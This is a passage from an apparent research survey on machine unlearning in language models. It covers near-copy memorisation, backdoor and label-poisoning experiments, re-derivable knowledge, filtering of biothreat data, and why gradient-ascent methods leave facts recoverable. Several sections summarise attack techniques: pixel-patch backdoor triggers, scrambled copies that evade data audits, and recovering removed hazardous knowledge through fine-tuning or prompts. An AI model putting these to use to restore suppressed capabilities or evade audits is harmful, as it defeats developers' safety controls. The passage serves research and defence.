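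*Apertus* (2025), a technical report on an open language model of that name, describes a safeguard that failed in this way. The developers used a training method called Goldfish Loss, which skips some tokens in each passage to keep the model from learning the whole of it. A fixed rule skips the same tokens whenever the same text appears. But if two versions of a passage differ by a single token, the rule can skip different tokens in each, and the model then learns from one version the tokens skipped in the other. The developers tested 10,672 passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, and found 22 that the model had strongly memorised, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution.

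One response is to count near copies as part of the training data, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) does when it treats any sequence within a chosen distance of a training sequence as a member. This is sensible for wording but doesn't work for facts, because near copies can state different facts. Many of the near copies in SlimPajama came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a template and change only the name and a few details, so an article about one village is a near copy of an article about another.

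### When only part of the data turns up

A developer who can't find all the relevant records may still be able to remove most of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether this works almost as well as removing them all. They used image classifiers, controlling how many records were bad and how many of those the developer knew about.

In one experiment they planted a backdoor. They took 500 training images from CIFAR-10 (1% of the data), turned a few pixels in the bottom right corner white, and gave all the images the same label. A model trained on this data learns to give that label to any image with the white patch. In the other experiment they swapped the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images, 10% of the data, so that the model would confuse the two. In both experiments they then revealed a random 10% to 100% of the altered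 images to the developer and applied five unlearning methods. Success meant correctly classifying new images with the white patch in the first experiment and new images of cats and dogs in the second.

Retraining from scratch without the known bad images, the usual gold standard, did best when the developer knew all of them. But on the backdoor it brought no improvement until the developer knew more than 80% of them. At 80%, the developer has removed 400 images, and the remaining 100, or 0.2% of the training data, were enough to keep the backdoor working. The developer could have a valid certificate for the removal of the 400 while an attacker could still use the white patch. Cao and Yang worried about an operator who finds only half of an attacker's samples, but here even finding 80% was not enough.

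Retraining worked better for the cats and dogs, where accuracy rose steadily as the developer found more of the swapped labels. Finding only some of the bad data can therefore help. Whether it does depends on how many examples a model needs to learn the unwanted behavior, and it needs very few to learn a backdoor.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the bad images. It shrinks parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, and doesn't try to imitate retraining. Accuracy on unaffected images fell by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, and the method didn't help at all with the cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues think it failed there because that effect is spread thinly over all the model's parameters, while the backdoor is concentrated in a few. For the backdoor, a few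 parameters were up to 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set, while in the cat-and-dog model no parameter's ratio reached 200.

Goel and colleagues conclude that a retrained model is no longer the right standard when bad data remains in the retain set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) agrees and adds that the task becomes harder as the known fraction shrinks. The experiments used small image classifiers, so they can't show whether knowledge of a birthplace in a language model behaves more like the backdoor or the cats and dogs. If it behaves like the backdoor, finding 12 of 40 documents would achieve nothing, and finding 32 might not achieve much more.

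### Could a better search find the rest?

A defender of retraining could reply that this is a search problem. If better tools let the developer find the other 28 documents, $S$ would equal $S^{\text{full}}$, and the original definition would give the right answer.

This argument has considerable merit. A search for the chemist's name near the word "Trieste" would probably find most of the forty documents in an afternoon, because nobody has hidden the chemist's birthplace. An attacker, by contrast, deliberately hides a backdoor. Goel and colleagues warn that using known bad records to detect the others may be impossible in realistic conditions, and they cite mathematical lower bounds for cases with few examples, many dimensions (each of their 500 poisoned images consists of 3,072 numbers) and a hard-to-spot manipulation.

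Finding most of the documents may not be enough, though. Suppose a search has a 90% chance of finding each relevant document, independently of the others. It will find 36 of the 40 on average, but the chance that it finds all of them is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. If the chance for each document rises to 99%, the chance of finding all 40 is still only 67%. A broader concept such as Harry Potter might appear in a million documents, and the same 99% search would leave about 10,000 of them in the retain set.

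The documents that a search misses also tend to differ from those it finds. They might use a nickname, call the city "Trst" (its Slovene name), or put the birthplace in a table far from the chemist's name. Goel and colleagues assumed that the known records were a random sample of the bad ones, which is what a developer gets by inspecting a random part of the data. Inspecting a tenth of CIFAR-10 would turn up about 50 of the 500 poisoned images. Random inspection doesn't work for rare facts. If 40 relevant documents lie among a billion, a random sample of a million has about a 4% chance of containing any.

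Data attribution might do better than searching for words. It tries to trace a model's output back to the training records that caused it, so in principle it could find a document that never mentions Trieste by name. But the redundancy in the invented example is a serious problem for any method that measures how the output would change if one document were missing. Removing any one of the forty documents that reveal the chemist's birthplace would change almost nothing, so all forty would score close to zero, like the billions of documents that have nothing to do with the chemist. A method might still rank the forty slightly above the rest, but somebody would then have to decide where to cut off the list.

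Training models on random halves of the data, as Hayes and colleagues did for membership inference, would give a clearer signal only if some halves contained very few of the forty documents. The chance that a random half contains none of them is about one in a trillion.

Some recent attribution research has the narrower aim of finding which tokens in a forget set carry the unwanted knowledge. The method in *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) masks the nouns in a question and measures how much this changes the probability of each token in the answer. If masking "chemist" lowers the probability of "Trieste" from 98% to 5%, "Trieste" gets a raw score of $|\ln 0.98 - \ln 0.05| \approx 3$, whereas the probability of a word like "in" would hardly change. The method combines this score with a measure of the model's uncertainty, with default weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and concentrates the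 unlearning on the highest-scoring tokens. This improved both forgetting and general ability in Wu and Zhou's tests, which included WMDP. The method makes better use of the documents the developer has already found, but it doesn't find documents missing from the forget set.

Another option is to give up looking. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, consider a developer who no longer has the training data and so can't name any forget set. The developer instead collects a small set of new examples that show the same kind of corruption, and briefly trains the model on them to make the problem worse. If $w$ is the model's original list of parameters and $w_{\text{proxy}}$ is the list after this extra training, the corrected model is

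$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \lambda\,(w_{\text{proxy}} - w)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how far to go. The method measures the direction in which the corruption moves the parameters and takes a step the opposite way.

For the chemist, this would mean writing a few new sentences about the birthplace, training the model on them, and subtracting the change. Nobody would need to find any of the forty documents. But the formula doesn't refer to a model trained without those documents, so following it doesn't establish that the result resembles one. The subtracted change might also include other things the new sentences share, such as the chemist's name or the style of a short biography.

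Methods like this rely on unlearning to spread from the given examples to the rest of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite some evidence that it can. In one study, a model made to unlearn the steps for committing theft could also lose the steps for making a bomb, which were not in the forget set. The study's explanation is that harmful answers of different kinds are related inside the model. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how large $S$ must be for this to work, and when a developer would do better to look for more of $S^{\text{full}}$ instead. Unlearning can also spread too far. Removing the chemist's birthplace from a model should not remove the birthplaces of other chemists.

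### A clear list with an unclear effect

Sometimes the forget set is clear, but it is hard to say what the model learned from it. Yoon and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A company trains its own model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions written by another company's language model. Its own model gets better at mathematics. The other company then demands that the solutions be unlearned, and nobody disputes which files those are.

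Suppose the model now solves 75% of new mathematics problems, and a model retrained without the solutions would solve 62%. (These figures are invented.) In terms of influence scores, the solutions have a strong cross-influence, because they raised the model's performance on problems they don't contain. The developer could train the model to refuse the original questions, and it would then pass an unlearning test made up of those questions. But it would still solve 75% of new problems, 13 percentage points more than it would have without the unauthorised data.

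Retraining equivalence handles this case well. Yoon and colleagues argue that an unlearned model must lose the skill to the extent that the retrained model lacks it, so here its success rate should fall to 62%. If the model could have learned as much from its other data, the retrained model would also solve 75%, and the developer could keep the skill. They accept that this standard is uncomfortable for developers, who usually want to delete the data and keep the ability. A method that does both may be useful, but in their view it isn't unlearning. They recommend testing on mathematics problems unlike those in the deleted files and comparing the results with the retrained model's.

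Their mathematics example is a thought experiment, but data poisoning provides experimental evidence. Attackers add poisoned samples to the training data to change how the model behaves on other inputs, which is a deliberate use of cross-influence. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned samples. Across several kinds of attack and model, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour the samples had caused, even though the samples were already known.

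Removing the 13 points is a well-defined task because the files that produced them are known. Removing mathematical reasoning altogether would be harder to define, because arithmetic appears in recipes and match reports, and proofs have much in common with legal arguments and computer programs. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition applies only where removing a well-defined subset of the data gives a meaningful model to compare with, and that some general abilities may have no such subset. Their example is edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of things in an image. Almost any photograph can help to teach it, so a developer who tried to collect the complete concept set could end up with nearly the whole training set, leaving almost no data to train the reference model.

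## Why can a model retrained without the data still know the answer?

Suppose the developer finds all forty documents that state the chemist's birthplace, deletes them, and trains a new model from scratch on everything else. By the original definition, no unlearning method can do better. But the new model may still answer "Trieste". It may have learned the birthplace from altered copies of the deleted pages, or inferred it from other statements that remain in the training data. Knowledge that a model can still get from the retain set this way is called re-derivable knowledge. Even if the model learned nothing about the birthplace in training, a user or a search tool can put it in the prompt.

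### Overlapping text

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the deleted text overlaps with text that stays. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages exactly. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

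The retrained model could still complete up to about 40% of the passages, or some 60,000, word for word. If the forget set is only the exact copies, this model has unlearned them perfectly.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the surviving passages and searched the data for text within 20 edits of each. They found near copies of every passage in the sample. The exact filter had left these copies in, and Shilov and colleagues have measured how near copies help a model memorise the original. The 40% share is probably higher than it would be for ordinary web pages, because the texts that models memorise tend to be ones people copy often. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same test on another model, OLMo-2-1B, many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

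Stricter filters helped a great deal. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage, and the retrained model then completed only about 1% of the passages. More of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen the page. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call "creative generalization", in which a model recreates a passage without near copies in its training data or an obvious pattern to follow. A thorough search can therefore remove most of a text's wording, but a five-token filter also deletes a lot of unrelated text that shares a common phrase.

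Somebody could also exploit the overlap deliberately. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for their models to have trained on, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 scrambled copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at short intervals, so that no long run of the original survived. In others they randomly changed the case of letters, which changes most of the tokens but leaves the text readable. After a little fine-tuning on such copies, models could often reproduce the original almost perfectly, larger models more reliably. Cutting the text into short overlapping pieces worked much less well. A dishonest developer could therefore delete every exact copy of a novel, keep scrambled ones, and still pass an audit that searched the training data for the novel's text.

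### Facts that follow from other facts

A filter for near copies doesn't help when the retained documents share no wording with the deleted ones but imply the same fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with an invented family. A model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can recover the third. (The rule ignores stepchildren.)

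They turn this into a definition. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model knows and $R$ a set of rules for deriving facts from one another. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything in $K$ and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as necessary. Removing a set of facts $U$ achieves "deep unlearning" of a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

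so that $k$ no longer follows from what is left. The set $U$ is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.

Suppose the forty documents are gone, but two others remain in the training data. In an interview, the chemist mentions being born in the family home (statement 1), and the photograph caption places that home in Trieste (statement 2). Neither statement alone says that the chemist was born in Trieste, but together they imply it. Deleting either one prevents the deduction, so there are two minimal sets, {1} and {2}.

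Now add a second pair. Statement 3 is that the chemist was born in the same city as the novelist Italo Svevo, and statement 4 is that Svevo was born in Trieste. The developer has to break both deductions, which leaves four minimal sets:

| Statements to remove | What else the model loses |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Only details of the chemist's birth |
| 1 and 4 | Svevo's birthplace |
| 2 and 3 | The location of the family home |
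| 2 and 4 | The location of the family home, and Svevo's birthplace |

The first option clearly does the least damage, but the developer can choose it only after finding both deductions. The number of options also grows quickly. Ten independent pairs would give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal sets of ten statements each. Each statement may also appear in many documents, and Svevo's birthplace is probably in thousands.

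To test existing unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues invented a hundred people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules, and fine-tuned four language models on these facts. For more than half of the family facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts that a model could forget to make the target impossible to deduce. Forgetting one fact could require forgetting over ten in all. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its loss on the target, could make a model forget the target fact alone with little other damage. Preventing the model from deducing the target was much harder. When a method had to remove at least 80% of a minimal set, the best average result was from gradient ascent on the small Llama 2, which kept only 77% of the other facts. Even then, the facts left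 in the set may be enough to derive the target.

These experiments tested unlearning methods, but retraining has the same problem. A model trained on everything except the forty documents could still learn from the interview and the caption.

The definition counts the birthplace as remembered even if the model never makes the deduction itself, since a user could ask two questions and combine the answers. But models can make some of these deductions unaided. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year's prize, without writing either down. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning and admits that researchers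 often can't be sure a model hasn't memorised the answer, although that seems unlikely for such an odd question. These deductions are easier for a model that can write out its steps.

Models reason this way more reliably for some kinds of deduction than for others. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on statements such as $a < b$ and $b < c$, then asked about $a < c$ without repeating the statements. Performance changed with the complexity of the task. Most earlier unlearning tests that involved several facts linked them only in simple chains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark with six logical types of question, along with attacks that try to recover the removed knowledge.

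### Hints spread over many documents

A deduction depends on a few definite statements, so a developer can block it by removing the right one. But a model can also infer a fact from thousands of weak hints, none of which matters much by itself.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving Paris the meaningless name "City 50337" and fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. For instance, City 50337 is about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which only places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually decides between them. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't copy the location of a close neighbour.

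They did this for five cities at once, with about 5,000 statements for each, and repeated the training ten times with different made-up names. No training document for this task identified any of the cities. When asked, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, a choice that requires knowing the country.

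A task with biased coins required more documents. The models were trained on the results of individual flips, and at least 122 flips are needed for 90% confidence that a coin lands heads 80% of the time rather than 70%. Treutlein and colleagues compared how much probability each model gave to "0.8", and this correctly sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the coin they had trained on. Deleting a small set of documents would not remove this information. If the data contained a thousand flips and the developer deleted half of them, the remaining 500 would still be more than enough to tell the coins apart.

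For the chemist, the hints might be memories of a fierce wind called the bora, Slovene-speaking neighbours, and summer afternoons at Miramare Castle. If these appeared in separate interviews that never named the city, a search for "Trieste" would find none of them. A model might still infer from them that Trieste was the most likely birthplace, as a well-travelled reader would.

Treutlein and colleagues built their datasets to make such inference possible, though, and ordinary training data contains far more irrelevant material. GPT-3.5 could write down the rule behind a simple function it had seen only through examples, such as $x + 14$, but had trouble with more complicated ones. Earlier research had found that a model trained on "A is B" may not learn that "B is A", so models don't learn everything that follows from their training data. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the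 time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their failures are poor evidence of what a current model can't infer.

Later experiments found similar inferences in settings other than hidden cities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were fine-tuned to choose risky options and could then report that they were risk-taking, although nothing in their training data stated this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples of behaviour. A developer might therefore delete a fact that an inference depends on and later train the model on harmless-looking data that supplies the fact again in another form.

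### Putting the knowledge back

Even if nothing in the retain set leads to the answer, a user can supply the missing information. In an example from *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a model knows that something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer then removes the tiger concept perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is, and it keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them to recognise zebras. A user who writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat has therefore given the model everything it needs to reason about tigers again.

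This works because of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task or concept from its prompt without any change to its parameters. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the unlearned one and $x$ a question about the forbidden concept, then for some prompt $p$

$$\hat M(p + x) \approx M(x)$$

Shumailov and colleagues stress that this applies to exact unlearning too, because a model that never trained on tigers can learn the definition in the same way. They conclude that a developer who wants to prevent certain uses of a model must also filter prompts and answers. They expect these filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

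Their paper makes an argument with no experiments of its own, and the argument is weaker the more the user has to supply. Someone who tells the model that the chemist was born in Trieste gains nothing by hearing it back. The argument is stronger when the model can fill in the rest of a short description from other knowledge. In their second example, the developer has removed every mention of the word "bomb", and a user describes a substance with the relevant properties under another name. The model can then draw on the chemistry it still has for school essays and give the user much more than the prompt contained.

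Many systems also put information back without any effort by the user. With retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt, so a chatbot could read the chemist's birthplace in an encyclopaedia just before answering. Agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, may also keep notes between sessions. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues point out that document stores, search indexes, caches and agents' memories can retain deleted information or reintroduce it after the developer has changed the model. Evidence about the model alone therefore doesn't show that the whole system has complied with a deletion request.

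Suppose an agent read the chemist's website and wrote "born in Trieste" in a summary. If the developer later retrains the model without the website, the summary remains. If the summary was never in the training data, it can't belong to the forget set, so the original definition doesn't cover it. Deleting the summary may not be enough either, because the agent may have copied it into a report or shared it with another agent. Xu and colleagues therefore want the operator to trace such copies and check again later that the information hasn't returned. They also distinguish the parts of a system that a request covers from those the operator can inspect. If an outside company confirms by email that it has deleted its copy, the operator still hasn't verified the removal.

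An image generator can learn a missing artistic style from a few examples. *Art-Free Generative Models* (2024) describes a generator trained on images that researchers had filtered to remove art. The researchers then trained a small add-on with a few examples of a chosen style, and people judged the resulting pictures comparable to those from generators trained on large amounts of art. The generator had already learned to depict trees and faces from other pictures, and needed the examples only for the style. If a painter's work is removed from a generator's training data, anyone with a few reproductions might still put the style back.

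### Leaving out a whole subject

The largest experiment of this kind had a more encouraging result, even though all these routes suggest that retraining without the data achieves very little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They removed almost anything that looked relevant, rather than trying to list every document that stated a particular fact. Although they weren't studying unlearning, their models are the closest available to models trained without the complete concept set.

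They first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. Their stronger filter deleted any document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version ran such documents from the final phase through a classifier and kept the ones it labeled harmless. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

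O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%, so they set aside questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and they compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but on ordinary multiple choice they did better than chance and worse than the unfiltered model. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably suffer.

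The filtered models couldn't reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining biology text, which is evidence that not everything can be re-derived. The filter removed the explicit statements, their near copies, and many documents that might have served as premises or hints, and this breadth probably helped prevent reconstruction. The City 50337 experiment instead kept thousands of documents chosen because they pointed to the answer.

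O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of papers about biological threats. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle, because producing WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000.

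But the filtered models could still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a new test of 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. This result is experimental support for the argument of *UnUnlearning*, although a person with access to the same paper could also just read it. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even with the summary in the prompt. However, none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

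The experiment was also limited by its models, which were small by current standards and answered questions directly, without long chains of reasoning. The unfiltered one scored only a little over 50% on the original questions. A much stronger model might derive more from the same filtered data. The result also may not apply to behaviour, since filtering out toxic text hasn't reliably produced models that resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise without any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

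Filtering a subject this thoroughly wastes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material but flagged over 8% of the training data for removal, and only 44% of what it flagged was unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this waste by filtering individual tokens, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. Another approach steers the unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, and the developer can then remove that part. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, some versions of this approach still work when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

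A model can also be made harder to teach than one that never saw the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also trained the model, at intervals, to do badly on such text. At a billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to learn the subject as a model that had only had its data filtered. A developer worried about misuse would prefer the model that is harder to teach. But it would fail the original definition of unlearning, because it learns medicine far more slowly than a retrained model would.

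### Is this a failure of the definition?

Defenders of the original definition can reply that most of these cases are not failures. The request named certain records, the model no longer depends on them, and whatever it learned from other people's documents was supposed to stay. The rule that Yoon and colleagues apply to mathematical skill also covers facts, so the model may keep any fact that the retrained model also knows. On this view, the training data can't settle whether a model that must forget a fact may still state others that imply it, because that is a policy decision.

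This reply is fully adequate when someone objects to the use of particular records, such as the patient who leaves a medical study, the chemist who wants only the website withdrawn, or the company whose worked mathematics solutions somebody used without permission. It is also adequate in practice for information that exists in one place and can't be inferred from anything else, such as an old telephone number that appeared only on the deleted page, because removing the record then removes the knowledge too. Shumailov and colleagues accept this distinction, since they explicitly exclude privacy requests from their argument.

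For requests about the knowledge itself, the reply is correct but doesn't help. A government that wants a model to be useless for making biological weapons doesn't care whether the model learned the method from a banned paper or a lawful textbook. If the chemist wants nobody to learn the birthplace from the chatbot, it doesn't matter that the chatbot worked it out from an interview and a photograph caption. Enlarging the forget set until the retrained model lacks the knowledge can work, and O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this for a whole subject. But somebody first has to decide how much biology to give up, and the definition gives no rule for where to stop. The resulting model can also still answer when the right page is in its prompt.

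The reply also assumes that the retain set contains only data that the developer may use, but it contains everything that nobody has asked to remove. Suppose a novelist has a book removed and the retrained model can still recite a chapter, as the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment recited passages whose exact copies were gone. If the model learned the chapter from lawful quotations in reviews and study guides, the defenders are right that it may stay. If it learned the chapter from pirated editions with a few words changed, the novelist never agreed to those copies either and didn't know to request their removal.

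## If a model stops answering, is the information gone?

A retrained model may still answer "Trieste" because it learned the birthplace from documents that nobody asked to delete. Conversely, an unlearned model may stop answering "Trieste" even though its parameters still contain the information. The most common unlearning methods for language models make this likely because they change the probability of particular answers.

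### Training in reverse

Ordinary training makes the training text more probable. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set, to make its text less probable. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the developer minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

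where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the training keeps pushing long after an answer has become rare, and this can ruin the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent on a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. When they then asked it what an invented author's parents did for a living, it repeated the word "always" over and over.

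Developers usually limit the damage by also training on retained text in the ordinary way. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) goes further and changes the formula itself:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable, so the updates shrink before they ruin the model. NPO is adapted from preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but NPO uses only the rejected ones.

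Both formulas refer to a particular response $y$. Neither refers to the fact that the response expresses.

### Where the probability goes

Suppose that a model, when asked where the chemist was born, answers "Trieste" with probability 0.70 and "the capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia", which is the same place, with probability 0.20. It divides the remaining 0.10 equally among ten other cities. The model gets these probabilities by computing a score called a logit for each answer, exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total. (Real models do this token by token, but the arithmetic is the same.)

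The developer now lowers only the logit of "Trieste" until its probability is 0.01. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the other answers share 0.99 in their old proportions. The paraphrase gets two thirds of that, or 0.66. The chance of a correct answer falls only from 0.90 to 0.67.

Gradient ascent favours the paraphrase even more. If the logits could move freely, a small step of size $\eta$ would change them by

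$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1 - p_y), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,p_j \quad \text{for every other answer } j$$

where $p$ is the current probability of an answer. Each alternative therefore gets a boost in proportion to how probable it already is. In the first step the paraphrase's logit rises by $0.20\eta$, and that of each other city by only $0.01\eta$. Repeating such steps until "Trieste" reaches 0.01 gives the last column:

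| Answer | Before | After lowering one logit | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trieste" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "The capital of Friuli-Venezia Giulia" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Ten other cities together | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The model is now more likely to give the right birthplace than before the unlearning. NPO wouldn't help, because it only shortens the steps and so would reach the same probabilities more slowly.

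*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets stronger as the suppressed answer becomes less probable. The same happens in the example, where the ten other cities first rise to a combined probability of 0.13, then lose nearly all of it once "Trieste" has become improbable.

In a real network, the logits can't change independently because all answers depend on the same parameters. A training step that lowers the logit for "Trieste" may also lower the one for the paraphrase, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable alternatives became more probable at first. The effect lasted under NPO, but it shrank under gradient ascent, which eventually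 damaged the model badly.

One test question was which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning with NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the unlearned model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

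This could have been an unlucky case or a good guess. But Li and colleagues also used a language model to rate how close the answers were in meaning to the original answers. NPO's answers were considerably closer than those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The retrained model's answers were also guesses, so guessing doesn't explain the difference.

The proposed remedy is to suppress the likely alternatives as well. One version penalises the tokens to which the model currently assigns the highest probability at each position, and another samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. The judge preferred the results to NPO's. A standard memorisation score had shown no problem with NPO. On a model with eight billion parameters, NPO scored 0.57, the same as the retrained model.

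### The same fact in another form

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) made models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, then asked for the facts in four forms: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell out character by character. The spelled-out form matters because a language model represents a whole word and its separate letters with different tokens, so training that suppresses one may not affect the other.

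The table gives the average probability, in percent, that Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) assigned to the correct answer.

| Method | Plain question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 46 | 77 | 71 | 42 |
| Gradient ascent | 27 | 40 | 57 | 36 |
| NPO | 25 | 36 | 57 | 35 |
| Rejection tuning | 19 | 51 | 67 | 34 |
| Concept redirection | 13 | 31 | 54 | 30 |

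Rejection tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the target. It cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on plain questions, the format it trains on, but by less than 6% on multiple choice. It also cut the probability by 48% on plain questions about people the model was supposed to remember, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse a type of question.

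Gradient ascent trains on running text, so it did about equally well on plain questions (a 42% cut) and blanks (49%). But it managed only a 20% cut on multiple choice and 15% on spelling. The multiple-choice questions tested the same facts as the blanks, except that the model had to output a letter such as "A", whose probability the training hadn't suppressed. Guessing explains some of that gap, but a model that had forgotten everything would pick the right letter out of four only about 25% of the time, and this one still did so 57% of the time.

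On another model, Mistral, gradient ascent reduced the probability of correct spelling much more, by 55% for the people to be forgotten. It also reduced it by 42% for the retained people, so most of the drop was general damage.

Ye and colleagues propose concept redirection, which edits one layer of the network so that the internal pattern for "Stephen King" becomes the pattern for someone else, such as Donald Trump. The model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. The edit takes seconds and did better than the other methods in all four formats. It doesn't try to imitate retraining, though, because a model trained without text about King would have no reason to give him Trump's biography.

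### What the benchmarks count as forgetting

Four benchmarks supply most of the evidence that unlearning works on language models. Yoon and colleagues checked which of them compare the unlearned model with a retrained one.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How it measures forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Relative probability of right and wrong answers | Yes |
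| MUSE | Books and news articles | Repeated wording, answers about the content, and membership inference | Only for membership inference |
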